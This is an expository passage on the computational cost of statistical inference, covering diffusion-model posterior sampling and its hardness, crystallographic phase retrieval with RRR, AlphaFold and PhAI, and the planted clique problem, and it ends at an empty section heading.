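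A page of $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible versions, but we can find the one with the lowest penalty by treating the page as a network of pipes. Water enters at a source that represents black and leaves by a drain that represents white. A pipe of capacity 1 connects each pixel to the terminal for its scanned colour, and pipes of capacity 0.7 connect neighbours. Cutting enough pipes to stop the flow splits the pixels into a black group and a white group, and the total capacity of the cut pipes is the penalty for that version. The cut with the smallest total, called the minimum cut, therefore gives the most probable page, and computers can find it in polynomial time. This works only if the model never favours different colours in neighbouring pixels, because that would require a pipe with negative capacity. Without that restriction, the problem is NP-hard in general.

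The same method can fill in covered pixels, which have no pipe to either terminal. But suppose a black bar two pixels thick passes under a thumb that covers five columns. Continuing the bar creates ten mismatched pairs of neighbours, five along each side, while ending it at both edges of the thumb creates only four. The method will therefore break the bar, although a person would assume it continued, and since the computation is exact, this error comes from the prior.

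### Diffusion models as priors

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn a much richer prior from examples. Developers add random noise to training images, from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely, and train a neural network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

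Such a network contains a prior because of an identity known as Tweedie's formula. If $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of images after adding noise of size $\sigma$, then

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{(\text{average clean image, given noisy image } x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand side, called the score, points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. A network that denoises well therefore gives the direction toward more probable images, but not a formula for their probabilities. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) note in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that accurate scores are enough to sample images in polynomial time, even from a complicated distribution.

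Posterior sampling reconstructs an image by drawing from the posterior, so that each image appears as often as the data and the prior together warrant. Unlike picking the single most probable image, this reflects the uncertainty that remains. If the data leave a 70% chance that someone's hair is dark and a 30% chance that it is fair, the most probable image always shows dark hair, while posterior samples show fair hair 30% of the time.

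Posterior sampling is also nearly as accurate as any method can be. Suppose some method's answer is within a distance $r$ of the true image with probability $1-\delta$. Given the data, a posterior sample has the same distribution as the true image, so it is also within $r$ of that answer with probability $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the sample and the true image are both within $r$ of the answer, and therefore within $2r$ of each other.

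For clean images, Bayes' rule accounts for the data by adding a simple term to the score. If the measurements have noise of size $\beta$, this term is $A^\top(y - Ax)/\beta^2$, which pulls the image towards agreement with the data. However, a diffusion model works mostly on noisy images. For those, the correct term depends on how well the data fit each clean image that might lie behind the noise, averaged over all such images, but the trained network supplies only the average image.

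A popular method called Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS) compares the data with the average of the clean images that a noisy image could turn out to be. If a noisy digit could be a 3 or an 8, DPS compares the data with a blur of the two. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, point out that such shortcuts bias the result. An older method, Langevin dynamics, can avoid noisy images by moving a clean image toward more probable ones in small steps with some randomness added. But it can take exponential time to cross from one group of plausible images to another.

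### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling gives correct posterior samples, but it was too slow for QMR-DT, where it meant discarding every simulated patient with the wrong symptoms. To reconstruct an image, it draws images from the prior and keeps each image $x$ with probability $e^{-\|Ax-y\|^2/2\beta^2}$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and falls quickly as the fit gets worse.

Good fits are again rare. Suppose that a random image matches each measurement one time in ten, independently of the others.

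| Measurements | Average number of draws | Time at a billion draws a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 10 seconds |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ | 3,200 years |
| 30 | $10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ years |

A billion draws a second is optimistic, since each draw can take a hundred or more passes through a large neural network. But measurements of real images are not independent, so an image that matches the first ten measurements of a face is more likely to match the eleventh. Even so, a scan can involve thousands of measurements.

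Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cost. For any distribution that a diffusion model can represent well, rejection sampling takes time at most

$$\text{poly}(n) \times \left(\frac{O(1)}{\beta\sqrt{\delta}}\right)^m$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate we are willing to accept. The noise appears in the formula because each measurement falls within a range of roughly fixed width, which contains about $1/\beta$ segments of width $\beta$. A random image has to land in the right segment for every measurement. An instrument that is twice as precise therefore multiplies the bound by $2^m$.

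### Hiding a code in an image

The other main result of Gupta and colleagues is that no method can do much better in general if one-way functions exist, an assumption examined in the discussion of encryption. For any number of measurements $m$ between $n^{0.01}$ and $n/2$, they construct a distribution of images with $n$ pixels for which drawing an image is fast but posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time. The noise is small, of order $1/\log^2 n$. The theorem holds even for samplers that are only required to come within 0.1 of a true posterior draw 90% of the time, for 90% of measurements.

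The argument starts with an image whose top half spells out a random string of bits $s$ and whose bottom half spells out $f(s)$, where $f$ is a one-way function. Such an image is easy to draw by choosing $s$ and computing $f(s)$. But if someone covers the top half, filling it in requires finding an $s$ that produces the visible $f(s)$, which amounts to inverting $f$.

This version has a gap. A diffusion model must denoise the images at every noise level, and at intermediate levels many different strings could have produced the same noisy image. Perhaps no reasonably small network could denoise such images. The difficulty might then lie in building the prior, and the example would show nothing about the difficulty of using it.

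Gupta and colleagues fix this by encoding the bottom half differently. Each pixel there takes a random value from a bell curve, restricted to a grid of evenly spaced values. For one value of the bit, the grid consists of multiples of some spacing, say 0.1, and for the other it is shifted by half a step. A pixel value of 0.30 represents one value of the bit, and 0.35 represents the other.

When the noise is much larger than the spacing, the two grids blur into the same bell curve, so denoising requires no information about $f$. With less noise, the two possible values in the top half are far enough apart for the network to recover $s$ and compute $f(s)$, which is the easy direction. These two ranges of noise overlap, so a network of polynomial size can denoise well at every noise level.

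Anyone with a fast posterior sampler could use it to invert $f$. Given a target $z$, they would make the bottom half of an image that encodes $z$, add the measurement noise, use the sampler to generate a matching image, and read the answer from its top half. Gupta and colleagues show that this would succeed at least a quarter of the time, but no fast algorithm can invert a one-way function that often.

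The covered half lies entirely in the null space. But if $f$ never gives the same output for two different inputs, the data and the prior together determine the covered half, and the reconstruction fails only for lack of computation.

If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling takes at least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ steps, which is exponential in the number of measurements $m$. Rejection sampling takes $2^{O(m \log\log n)}$ steps on the same example, up to a polynomial factor, so it is close to the best possible. The new 3-SAT methods of October 2026 rule out exponential hardness for functions that a circuit of about $m$ gates can compute, but not for functions that need larger circuits.

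These bounds still stand. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (November 2026) concludes from them that no posterior sampler can be both fast and approximately correct in the worst case. Bruna and Han give a separate proof of hardness. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) explains that this proof uses the Ising model, a network of two-state units much like the black-and-white pixels, except that some pairs may be more likely to differ than to match.

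### Why photographs may be easier

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people run approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results. They suggest this is because real images have helpful properties that their example lacks.

One likely property is that a rough reconstruction narrows down the possible images. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, consider a simplified version of the hard example, with $2^{n/2}$ separate clusters of images, one for each string $s$. Given an estimate within a distance of 1/3 of the whole true image, including the covered half, only one cluster is close enough, and the remaining problem is Gaussian and easy. They conclude that the only hard part may be finding the right neighbourhood. Compressed sensing can often do this in MRI.

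In an ordinary photograph, the part covered by a thumb usually relates to the visible part in a simple way. A cheek continues smoothly under the thumb, and the two sides of a face look alike. One exception is a photograph of a password written next to its encrypted form. If the thumb covers the password, the visible part may still determine it completely, but no image model could be expected to fill it in, because encryption scrambles the password.

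### When posterior sampling is provably fast

Since 2025 several groups have tried to prove that posterior sampling is fast when the distribution of images has a simpler shape. Xun and colleagues prove it for a strongly log-concave prior, meaning that the logarithm of the prior's density bends downwards everywhere, so the prior has a single peak. Their method starts with an image from the diffusion model and treats the measurements as extremely noisy, so that almost any image fits. It then reduces the assumed noise in stages, running Langevin dynamics briefly at each one. The gradual reduction keeps the image in the region where the network's scores are reliable.

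The distribution of real images has more than one peak, so Xun and colleagues also prove a local version of their result. The prior can have a complicated overall shape, provided that it is close to log-concave around typical images and that a rough first estimate is available. For example, the distribution of points scattered close to a circle is far from log-concave as a whole, but nearly log-concave along any short stretch of the circle. If any method, however slow, can reconstruct the image to within $r$, theirs can reconstruct it to within $2r$ in polynomial time. It is not known whether photographs or scans satisfy the condition, which is hard to check when the prior exists only as a neural network.

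Parulekar and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the images but prove a weaker result. They assume that the prior has smooth scores and no heavy tails, that those scores are known exactly, and that the measurement penalty is smooth and convex. Their method then samples in polynomial time from a distribution that is close to the posterior for a slightly noisier prior and also close, in a local sense, to the true posterior. If two quite different faces fit the data, for instance, the local guarantee ensures accurate detail for each face but not that the two appear in the right proportions. The guarantee about the noisier prior is meant to limit errors in those proportions.

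Chang and colleagues allow posteriors with several peaks, as long as the peaks are not too sharply separated for how widely the images are spread. The cost of their method depends on a number they call $\kappa_y$, which is the best possible fit to the data divided by the average fit over the prior:

$$\kappa_y = \frac{\max_x P(y \mid x)}{\text{average of } P(y \mid x) \text{ over images drawn from the prior}}$$

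This is exactly the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs, which is $10^{30}$ in the example with 30 measurements. The number of simulated images in their guarantee grows in proportion to $\kappa_y$, so the guarantee is useful when the data are roughly what the prior predicts, but in general the computation still grows exponentially. Jiao and colleagues prove that their sampler converges to the true posterior, but only as the number of steps goes to infinity, so the theorem does not bound the running time.

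The clearest positive result is for sparse signals. Lee and colleagues assume that each of $n$ values is zero with probability $1 - s/n$ and otherwise comes from a bell curve, so that about $s$ of them are non-zero. This prior has many peaks, one for each set of positions. They prove that a simple annealed Langevin method, guided by a diffusion model with accurate scores, samples from the posterior in polynomial time. It needs a number of random measurements roughly proportional to $s$, which is close to the fewest possible. With noise of size $\sigma$ below 1 and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the number of steps is about

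$$\frac{n^6}{m\, s^2 \sigma^2 \varepsilon^6}$$

With 100 measurements of a signal that has 1,000 values, 10 of them non-zero, and with $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$ both equal to 0.1, this comes to $10^{22}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 300,000 years. This is a guaranteed maximum, and the method may well finish much sooner, but a proof that a method runs in polynomial time does not show that it is practical.

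### Accuracy and running times in practice

In practice, researchers use far fewer steps. Jiao and colleagues tested their method, Posterior-DDIM, with 100 network passes per image, and tested DPS with 1,000. In one task, half the pixels were missing at random, and in another, each measurement was the average of a 4 by 4 block of pixels. Both tasks included noise of about 5% of the brightness range.

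The usual measure of accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels means the average squared error is ten times smaller. The "no prior" column shows the standard least-squares solution, which has no component in the null space.

| Task | Images | No prior | DPS | Posterior-DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pixels missing | Faces | 13.70 | 32.80 | 33.23 |
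| Half the pixels missing | Varied photographs | 14.21 | 30.15 | 31.06 |
| 4 × 4 blocks averaged | Faces | 23.64 | 27.98 | 29.84 |
| 4 × 4 blocks averaged | Varied photographs | 21.85 | 24.44 | 25.90 |

For faces with half the pixels missing, the prior reduces the typical error from about 21% of the brightness range to about 2%. The gain is large partly because the missing pixels are scattered, so nearly all of them have visible neighbours. A single hole of the same size would be much harder to fill. When the measurements are block averages, fifteen-sixteenths of the image is in the null space, and Posterior-DDIM's typical error is about 3% for faces and 5% for varied photographs. Faces are easier because they resemble each other more, so the model's prior is more informative.

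Jiao and colleagues found that their results on the block-averaging task stopped improving after about 80 passes, so running this method for longer would not recover the remaining detail. A lack of evidence and prior knowledge limits recovery here, whereas a lack of computation limited it for the coded images of Gupta and colleagues.

A slower method, from Xun and colleagues, took roughly two hours per task to refine DPS reconstructions of 1,000 faces on four A100 graphics processors. Longer runs brought the images closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but by a standard statistical measure they made the images as a group less like real photographs. When filling in missing pixels, the longest runs beat DPS on both measures.

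The two measures can disagree because the average of all the posterior samples has the smallest expected squared error but is blurrier than any of them. When Jiao and colleagues averaged four reconstructions of each block-averaged face, the PSNR rose from 29.84 to 30.35 while the measure of realism got worse. A high PSNR is therefore weak evidence that a method samples correctly from the posterior. Two benchmarks, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) and *PosteriorBench* (2026), are designed to test directly whether a method samples correctly.

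### Invented detail

When a diffusion model fills in the null space, the result can look as sharp as the parts that the instrument measured. In Chang and colleagues' tests on blurred faces of 64 by 64 pixels, DPS gave one person an incomplete left hand and another an unnatural mouth when restoring images with motion blur. With a more complicated kind of blur, it added false details to a face and to textures. The images shown were the best of 24 runs by two measures of accuracy, so these errors were not just unlucky draws. Chang and colleagues' own method made fewer visible errors, and across 128 images its PSNR on the complicated blur was 28.44, against 20.96 for DPS.

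DPS and their method used the same trained network as a prior, so the prior alone can't explain the difference. At least some of the false detail must have come from how DPS combines the prior with the data.

Invented detail that lies in the null space has no effect on the measurements, so checking a reconstruction against them will not reveal it. Comparing several samples is more informative. When Chang and colleagues mapped how much each pixel varied over the 24 runs, the areas of high variation overlapped with some of the areas of high error. A doctor could use such a map to see which parts of a scan to distrust.

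The map shows only where the model's samples differ, so it can miss an error that they all share. Suppose a hospital trained its model entirely on healthy brains, and a patient has a small lesion that the shortened scan barely registers. Every sample may then show the same healthy tissue, and the map would show little uncertainty there. Drawing more samples would not help, but measuring some of the skipped wave patterns might.

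## Finding a crystal's structure from X-ray intensities

A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, which crystallographers use to locate its atoms. Each spot comes from one wave in the crystal's electron density, which is highest around the atoms. The detector records the strength of each wave but not its phase.

In one dimension, if we divide the crystal's repeating unit into $N$ places, the density at place $x$ is

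$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} |F_q| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi q x}{N} + \phi_q\right)$$

Here $|F_q|$ is the strength of wave $q$, and $\phi_q$ is its phase, which gives the position of its crests. The brightness of a spot determines $|F_q|^2$ but not $\phi_q$. Different phases produce different densities that all fit the measurements equally well. Crystallographers call the task of finding the right phases the phase problem.

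Elser, Lan and Bendory (2017) point out in *Benchmark problems for phase retrieval* that the measured intensities supply only about half as many numbers as there are points where the electron density must be found. The rest has to come from prior knowledge, mainly that atoms are compact and the space between them is nearly empty. Experimenters can't collect more data from a single molecule instead, because it scatters too few X-rays. A virus particle 30 nanometres across scatters an average of about 0.1 X-rays into the detector during an experiment. A crystal lines up a huge number of identical copies so that their signals add.

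### What the intensities keep and lose

The strengths carry the same information as the density's autocorrelation, which records how far apart the atoms are. Suppose a repeating unit has eight places, with atoms at three of them:

1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0

We compute the autocorrelation by sliding a copy of the sequence along the original and counting, for each shift, the positions where both have an atom. The copy wraps around at the end because the crystal repeats.

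| Shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shifts of 5, 6 and 7 repeat the counts for 3, 2 and 1. The table shows that there are three atoms, separated by 1, 2 and 3. It does not show where the atoms are in the unit or which way round they are, since the mirror image 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 gives the same counts.

We can rebuild the sequence from the table. Two atoms must be 1 apart, so we put them at places 0 and 1. The third atom must be 2 from one of them and 3 from the other, so it can only be at place 3 or 6. These two answers are mirror images.

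A fourth atom can make the data ambiguous. The sequences 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 are not shifted or mirrored copies of each other, but both give the counts 4, 2, 1, 2, 2, so no amount of computation could tell them apart. Such cases occur in real crystals, but Elser (2016), in *The complexity of bit retrieval*, describes them as extremely rare. Bendory and Edidin (2020), in *Toward a mathematical theory of the crystallographic phase retrieval problem*, conjecture that the strengths determine almost every signal, apart from shifts, reflections and an overall change of sign, as long as no more than half the places are occupied. In a protein crystal, atoms occupy about 1% of the places. The conjecture is unproved, but it suggests that the usual obstacle is computation rather than ambiguous data.

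Placing atoms one at a time takes only polynomial time if we can read off every separation. With $K$ atoms there are $K(K-1)$ separations, or 9,900 for 100 atoms, and they start to overlap. Repetition makes this worse. In an isolated molecule, the longest separations stand apart at the edge of the pattern, but in a crystal they all fold back into one repeating unit. Elser and colleagues measure the crowding by

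$$\mu = \frac{K^2}{V}$$

where $V$ is roughly the number of positions that the data can distinguish.

### Searching with relaxed-reflect-reflect

The waves that add up to the right density must have the measured strengths, and the density must be zero except at a limited number of places. Either condition is easy to impose alone. To make the density sparse, we keep its largest values and set the rest to zero. To match the measured strengths, we split the density into waves, replace their strengths with the measured ones, keep their phases and add the waves up again.

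Simply alternating between the two gets stuck within a few rounds, at a density that nearly satisfies both conditions. Crystallographers use more effective relatives of this method. Relaxed-reflect-reflect (RRR) is a simple example:

1. Start with a random density $\rho$.
2. Keep the largest values of $\rho$ and set the rest to zero. Call the result $\rho_1$.
3. Go back to $\rho$ and reverse the sign of every value that step 2 set to zero. This gives $2\rho_1 - \rho$.
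4. Impose the measured strengths on the result of step 3. Call this $\rho_2$.
5. Replace $\rho$ with $\rho + \beta(\rho_2 - \rho_1)$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 2, such as 0.5.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $\rho_2$ is almost sparse.

For example, if $\rho$ is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7) and we allow two atoms, then $\rho_1$ is (0.9, 0, 0, 0.7), and step 3 gives (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.7).

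If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are equal, they satisfy both conditions and the problem is solved. If they differ, step 5 changes $\rho$ again. Near a density that almost satisfies both conditions, the difference between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ stays nearly constant from one round to the next, so the steps add up and move $\rho$ away from that density.

RRR reaches the solution suddenly rather than gradually. Elser and colleagues tracked the fraction of the density's power (the sum of its squared values) that lay in the permitted places. In one difficult run with 100 atoms, this fraction stayed around 55% for almost the whole search, then jumped above the 95% they required of a solution.

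### How the cost grows

To measure how much computation this takes, Elser and colleagues simulated noisy data from artificial crystals on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels. They made easy versions, in which a few waves were unusually strong, and hard versions, in which the strengths were more even. The table gives the average number of iterations over 20 runs.

| Atoms | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
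| 100 | 74 | 140 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2,600 | 37,000 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 350,000 | 9.3 million | 1.4 billion |

An iteration took about a millisecond, so the hardest case in the table took 16 days on average. RRR found a solution in every run. Each increase of 1 in $\mu$ multiplied the number of iterations by 1.56 for the easy versions, 1.72 for the medium ones and 1.93 for the hard ones. With 330 atoms, the easy version took about an hour, and Elser and colleagues estimated that the hard one would take three years.

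Bendory and Edidin found the same pattern in sequences of 50 and 100 places. They ran RRR on 500 random sequences for each number of non-zero entries, and the median number of iterations rose exponentially with that number. They believe this reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than a flaw in RRR, since they know of no polynomial-time method. But tests of one algorithm can't rule out a faster one, and nobody has proved that none exists.

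Fast methods with guarantees exist for a related problem, in which each measurement gives the strength of a random combination of pixels. According to *Stability of Sparse Crystallographic Phase Retrieval* (2026), these guarantees depend on the randomness and do not directly apply to the waves that a crystal scatters.

### Bit retrieval

Elser's 2016 paper studies bit retrieval, a simplified version of the problem in which a sequence of $N$ values, each +1 or −1, must be found from its autocorrelation. With exact data, the fastest known method begins by factoring a whole number of about $N \log N$ bits. This takes more than polynomial but much less than exponential time.

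A little noise rules this method out. Suppose that every count in the autocorrelation, apart from the one for a shift of zero, is off by 2, and we don't know in which direction. The data still contain nearly as much information about the answer. If we flip one sign in the correct sequence, the probability that the altered sequence also fits the noisy data is

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{(N-1)/2}$$

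for odd $N$, which is less than one in a million when $N$ is 101. Elser conjectures that larger changes are just as easy to exclude, so that the answer remains essentially unique. But the noise changes the number that the method has to factor, and every known method that tolerates noise takes exponential time.

One of these methods, branch and bound, fixes the signs one at a time. After each choice it solves an easier problem, in which the remaining values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the waves can be weaker than measured. If the easier problem has no solution, the method abandons that choice. Elser estimates that the work required grows as $2^{0.564N}$ on the hardest sequences, whose waves are almost equally strong. The work for RRR grows more slowly, as about $2^{0.504N}$ on the hardest sequences and $2^{0.212N}$ on typical ones. The table leaves out constant factors.

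| $N$ | RRR, typical | RRR, hardest | Branch and bound, hardest | All sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 \times 10^3$ | $4 \times 10^7$ | $3 \times 10^8$ | $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^6$ | $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{17}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 200 | $6 \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{30}$ | $9 \times 10^{33}$ | $2 \times 10^{60}$ |

At a billion iterations a second, RRR would solve a typical sequence of 200 signs in under two hours, while one of the hardest would take 70 trillion years. Both times are rough estimates, extrapolated from curves fitted to experiments on much shorter sequences.

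RRR is still far better than guessing. Elser ran it 200,000 times on a hard sequence of 43 signs, and it took an average of 170,000 iterations per run. There are about 9 trillion such sequences, and 172 of them are correct, counting the answer's shifts, reflections and sign changes, so random guessing would take about 50 billion tries. Elser has some evidence about why RRR searches so efficiently, but no full explanation.

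### How crystallographers solve real structures

Despite this exponential growth, the Cambridge Structural Database holds more than 1.25 million crystal structures, according to Physics Today's *AI can solve the crystallographic phase problem* (2024). One reason is that small molecules produce little crowding. Elser and colleagues list a crystal with 164 non-hydrogen atoms and a $\mu$ of only 0.58, which an algorithm related to RRR solved in 100 iterations. The hardest comparable real case they knew of had a $\mu$ of about 13, compared with 39 for their largest artificial crystals.

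Large proteins are harder, partly because their crystals are less orderly. Atom positions vary from one copy of the protein to the next, which blurs the average density and makes sparsity a weaker constraint. Crystallographers therefore look for other information.

Heavy atoms make a structure much easier to find. The height of a peak in the autocorrelation is proportional to the product of the atomic numbers of the two atoms that produce it. Mercury's atomic number is 80 and carbon's is 6, so two mercury atoms give a peak of 6,400 units, a mercury and a carbon give 480, and two carbons give 36. The tallest peaks can be used to locate the mercury atoms, and the middle ones to locate each lighter atom relative to them, without untangling all the separations between light atoms.

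Extra experiments can supply evidence about the phases. Crystallographers may add heavy atoms to a crystal and compare the spots before and after, or choose X-rays that a particular element scatters in a distinctive way. Suppose an unknown wave has strength 3, and the added atoms contribute a known wave of strength 1. The combined strength is 4 if the crests coincide and 2 if the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other. A value in between usually leaves two possible phases, so crystallographers need another measurement or prior knowledge to choose between them.

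The most common method for proteins is molecular replacement, which starts from a known structure that is likely to resemble the new one. Software rotates the known structure and moves it around the repeating unit until its predicted spots best match the measured ones. For one rigid molecule, the software searches over three angles and three coordinates instead of thousands of phases. The placed model supplies approximate phases, which the software combines with the measured strengths to draw a first map of the density. Crystallographers correct the model to fit this map, recalculate the phases and the map, and repeat.

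With better data, less of the model has to be correct. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) gives rough requirements. Resolution here means the finest detail that the data capture. One ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

| Resolution of the data | Starting model needed |
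|---|---|
| Finer than about 1 Å | A single atom |
| Finer than about 2.2 Å | A small, accurate fragment, such as one helix |
| About 3 Å | The whole structure, with a typical error below 1 Å |

Molecular replacement used to require someone to have solved a similar protein already. When nobody had, crystallographers usually had to do the extra experiments.

### Starting from an AlphaFold prediction

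AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. McCoy and colleagues tried AlphaFold2's predictions as starting models for molecular replacement on 34 crystals from a blind prediction contest, and 31 could be solved. The one complete failure was a coiled coil, a structure of helices wound around each other, for which a generic helix worked as a starting model.

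In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on more difficult cases. They took all 215 protein structures released over about six months whose original investigators had used an extra experiment based on distinctive scattering. Crystallographers usually run this experiment when they expect molecular replacement to fail. Terwilliger and colleagues left out the data from it and started from AlphaFold predictions instead. After each round of corrections, they gave AlphaFold the improved model as a template for a new prediction.

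This solved 187 of the 215 structures, or 87%. AlphaFold's training data ended in April 2018, more than three years before these structures were released, so it could not have memorised them. Its confidence scores were higher in the successful cases, where an average of 90% of the amino acids had at least moderate scores, compared with 50% in the failures.

Crystallographers can also detect most bad predictions from the X-ray data. They set aside some of the X-ray measurements and check how well the finished model predicts them. The median mismatch was 0.30 for the successful cases, and most of the failures had a mismatch above 0.5, a poor score for the placement of the model, or both. Checking against the measurements is much less useful for an MRI reconstruction with invented detail in the null space, because that detail has no effect on the measurements.

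*The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (2024) reports a similar test on 408 later structures. Predictions with little or no editing again solved 87%, although the test for success was more lenient. Splitting the predictions into separately movable parts solved another 4%, and other software solved most of the rest. No variant solved the last 12 structures (3%). The 408 were chosen because they were likely to be difficult. Investigators solved another 10,084 structures by molecular replacement in the same period, so the 12 failures are about 0.1% of the total. Coiled coils and proteins with few known relatives were the hardest to solve.

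By 2025, crystallographers routinely used predicted protein structures as starting models. *Project automation in CCP4 Cloud* describes an automated workflow that produces a refined model from a protein's sequence and X-ray data, using AlphaFold to generate the starting structure. AlphaFold 3 has probably not changed the success rate much for single proteins, since the 2026 review *Transforming the Landscape of Drug Innovation in AI Era* reports an average confidence score of about 94 out of 100, compared with 92 for AlphaFold2.

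Other researchers have combined the two sources of information in one network. In *Completion of partial structures using Patterson maps*, Pan, Dramko and colleagues (2025) trained a network on autocorrelations and incomplete AlphaFold predictions. The network filled in missing pieces and improved the phases, but the tests used simulated crystals of protein fragments 15 amino acids long.

### Predicting the phases of small molecules

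PhAI, a neural network introduced in 2024 by researchers in Copenhagen and Frankfurt, estimates phases directly from the measured strengths. Its developers trained it on 49 million artificial crystals and tested it on 2,300 real ones, with molecules of up to about 50 atoms. Physics Today reports that it found the correct structure in every case, using 10–20% of the data that established methods usually need.

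The test covered small repeating units, about 10 Å long, with a few simple types of symmetry. In the most common type of symmetry, each phase can take only two values, so finding a phase means finding one bit. A thousand waves still have $2^{1000}$ possible combinations of phases.

*The AI-based phase-seeding (AI-PhaSeed) method* (2025) extended PhAI to 1,505 real crystals with larger repeating units. On its own, PhAI correctly placed fewer than 20% of the atoms in most of these crystals. The paper therefore used PhAI's phases only as a starting point for conventional software, and compared them with other starting points.

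| Method | Structures solved |
|---|---|
| Random starting phases | 84.3% |
| PhAI's starting phases | 86.7% |
| Correct starting phases | 97.1% |
| Established direct methods | 99.1% |

PhAI's phases raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points over random ones, so the conventional software accounted for most of the successes. Direct methods, which use statistical relationships between the phases of strong waves, had a higher success rate than either. PhAI's learned prior was most useful when the data were limited. When the researchers removed the finer detail, leaving a resolution of 1.4 Å or worse, combining PhAI with direct methods solved more structures than direct methods alone.

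Newer networks are designed to skip the density map, which is hard to interpret at low resolution. *XDXD* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate atomic positions directly from low-resolution data. *Generative Refinement* (2025) is intended to produce a finished structure from diffraction data without human intervention.

### Who paid for the search

For most new proteins, AlphaFold has removed the need to search for phases or do extra experiments. Crystallographers only have to place and correct a model, which is much less work. But AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that crystallographers and other structural biologists had filled over decades. Each crystal structure in it had already required someone to solve a phase problem, often with extra experiments. Training also took a large amount of computation, but it doesn't have to be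 repeated for each new crystal.

AlphaFold also uses the amino-acid sequences of the protein and its relatives, which the X-ray measurements do not contain. It makes its first prediction without the X-ray data, so its success doesn't show that anyone has found a fast way to recover phases from intensities. The artificial crystals of Elser and colleagues have randomly scattered atoms and no amino-acid sequences, so AlphaFold could not predict their structures.

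PhAI comes closer to replacing the search because it works from the strengths of the spots. It is an example of amortised inference, trained on made-up crystals whose spots are easy to calculate. So far it has worked well only for small structures. In the larger crystals, its phases became less accurate as the number of atoms and the size of the repeating unit increased.

Finding a crystal's structure from X-ray intensities is still difficult where there are fewer solved structures to learn from. As of August 2025, the Protein Data Bank held 236,889 protein structures but only about 9,000 RNA structures. *Crystal structure of a tRNA acceptor-stem mimic at 1.94 Å resolution* (2026) describes an initial attempt to solve an RNA crystal with predictions from AlphaFold 3. The program paired the RNA's bases correctly but gave the overall shape a very low confidence score, and the attempt failed.

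## Finding a hidden group in a random network

Crystallographers can often skip the search for phases because proteins resemble one another. The planted clique problem is a test case without this shortcut. A network has $n$ members, and a coin flip decides whether each pair is linked. Someone then picks $k$ members at random and adds every missing link between them, so that they form a clique, a group in which every pair is linked. The task is to find the group from the list of links alone. Solving one network gives no clues about the next, because the links and the group are random each time.

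Wein acknowledges that the problem has no strong practical motivation. Researchers study it because it is a very simple example of a statistical-computational gap, and because they can convert it into many other inference problems.

### Three ranges of group size

According to Wein, the largest clique in a purely random network of $n$ nodes has about $2\log_2 n$ members, or about 40 in a network of a million. Nobody can identify a hidden group much smaller than this, because similar groups occur by chance. A larger group can be identified in principle, but fast methods are known only for groups of around $\sqrt{n}$ or more.

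| Group size | With $n$ = 1,000,000 | Can we find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2\log_2 n$ | Below about 40 | No, whatever the method |
| Between $2\log_2 n$ and roughly $\sqrt{n}$ | About 40 to 1,000 | In principle, but no fast method is known |
| Above roughly $\sqrt{n}$ | Above about 1,000 | Yes, quickly |

The formula $2\log_2 n$ is an approximation that improves as $n$ grows. A random network of a million nodes has an expected 131 cliques of size 33 but only 0.0005 of size 34, so a clique of size 41 is almost certainly the hidden group.

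We could find a group of about 40 by checking every set of 40 members. There are about $10^{192}$ such sets, and checking them all at a billion sets a second would take $4 \times 10^{175}$ years. A better search would build up sets one member at a time and drop any set that is not a clique. But the network contains about $4 \times 10^{46}$ cliques of size 16 by chance, and the search would have to consider a large share of them. In general, exhaustive search takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential.

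Finding cliques in arbitrary networks is NP-hard. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other, and reports that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group. The planted version, in which the clique is hidden in a random network, is an average-case problem, so fast methods can still succeed when the clique is large.

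### Why the group disappears into the noise

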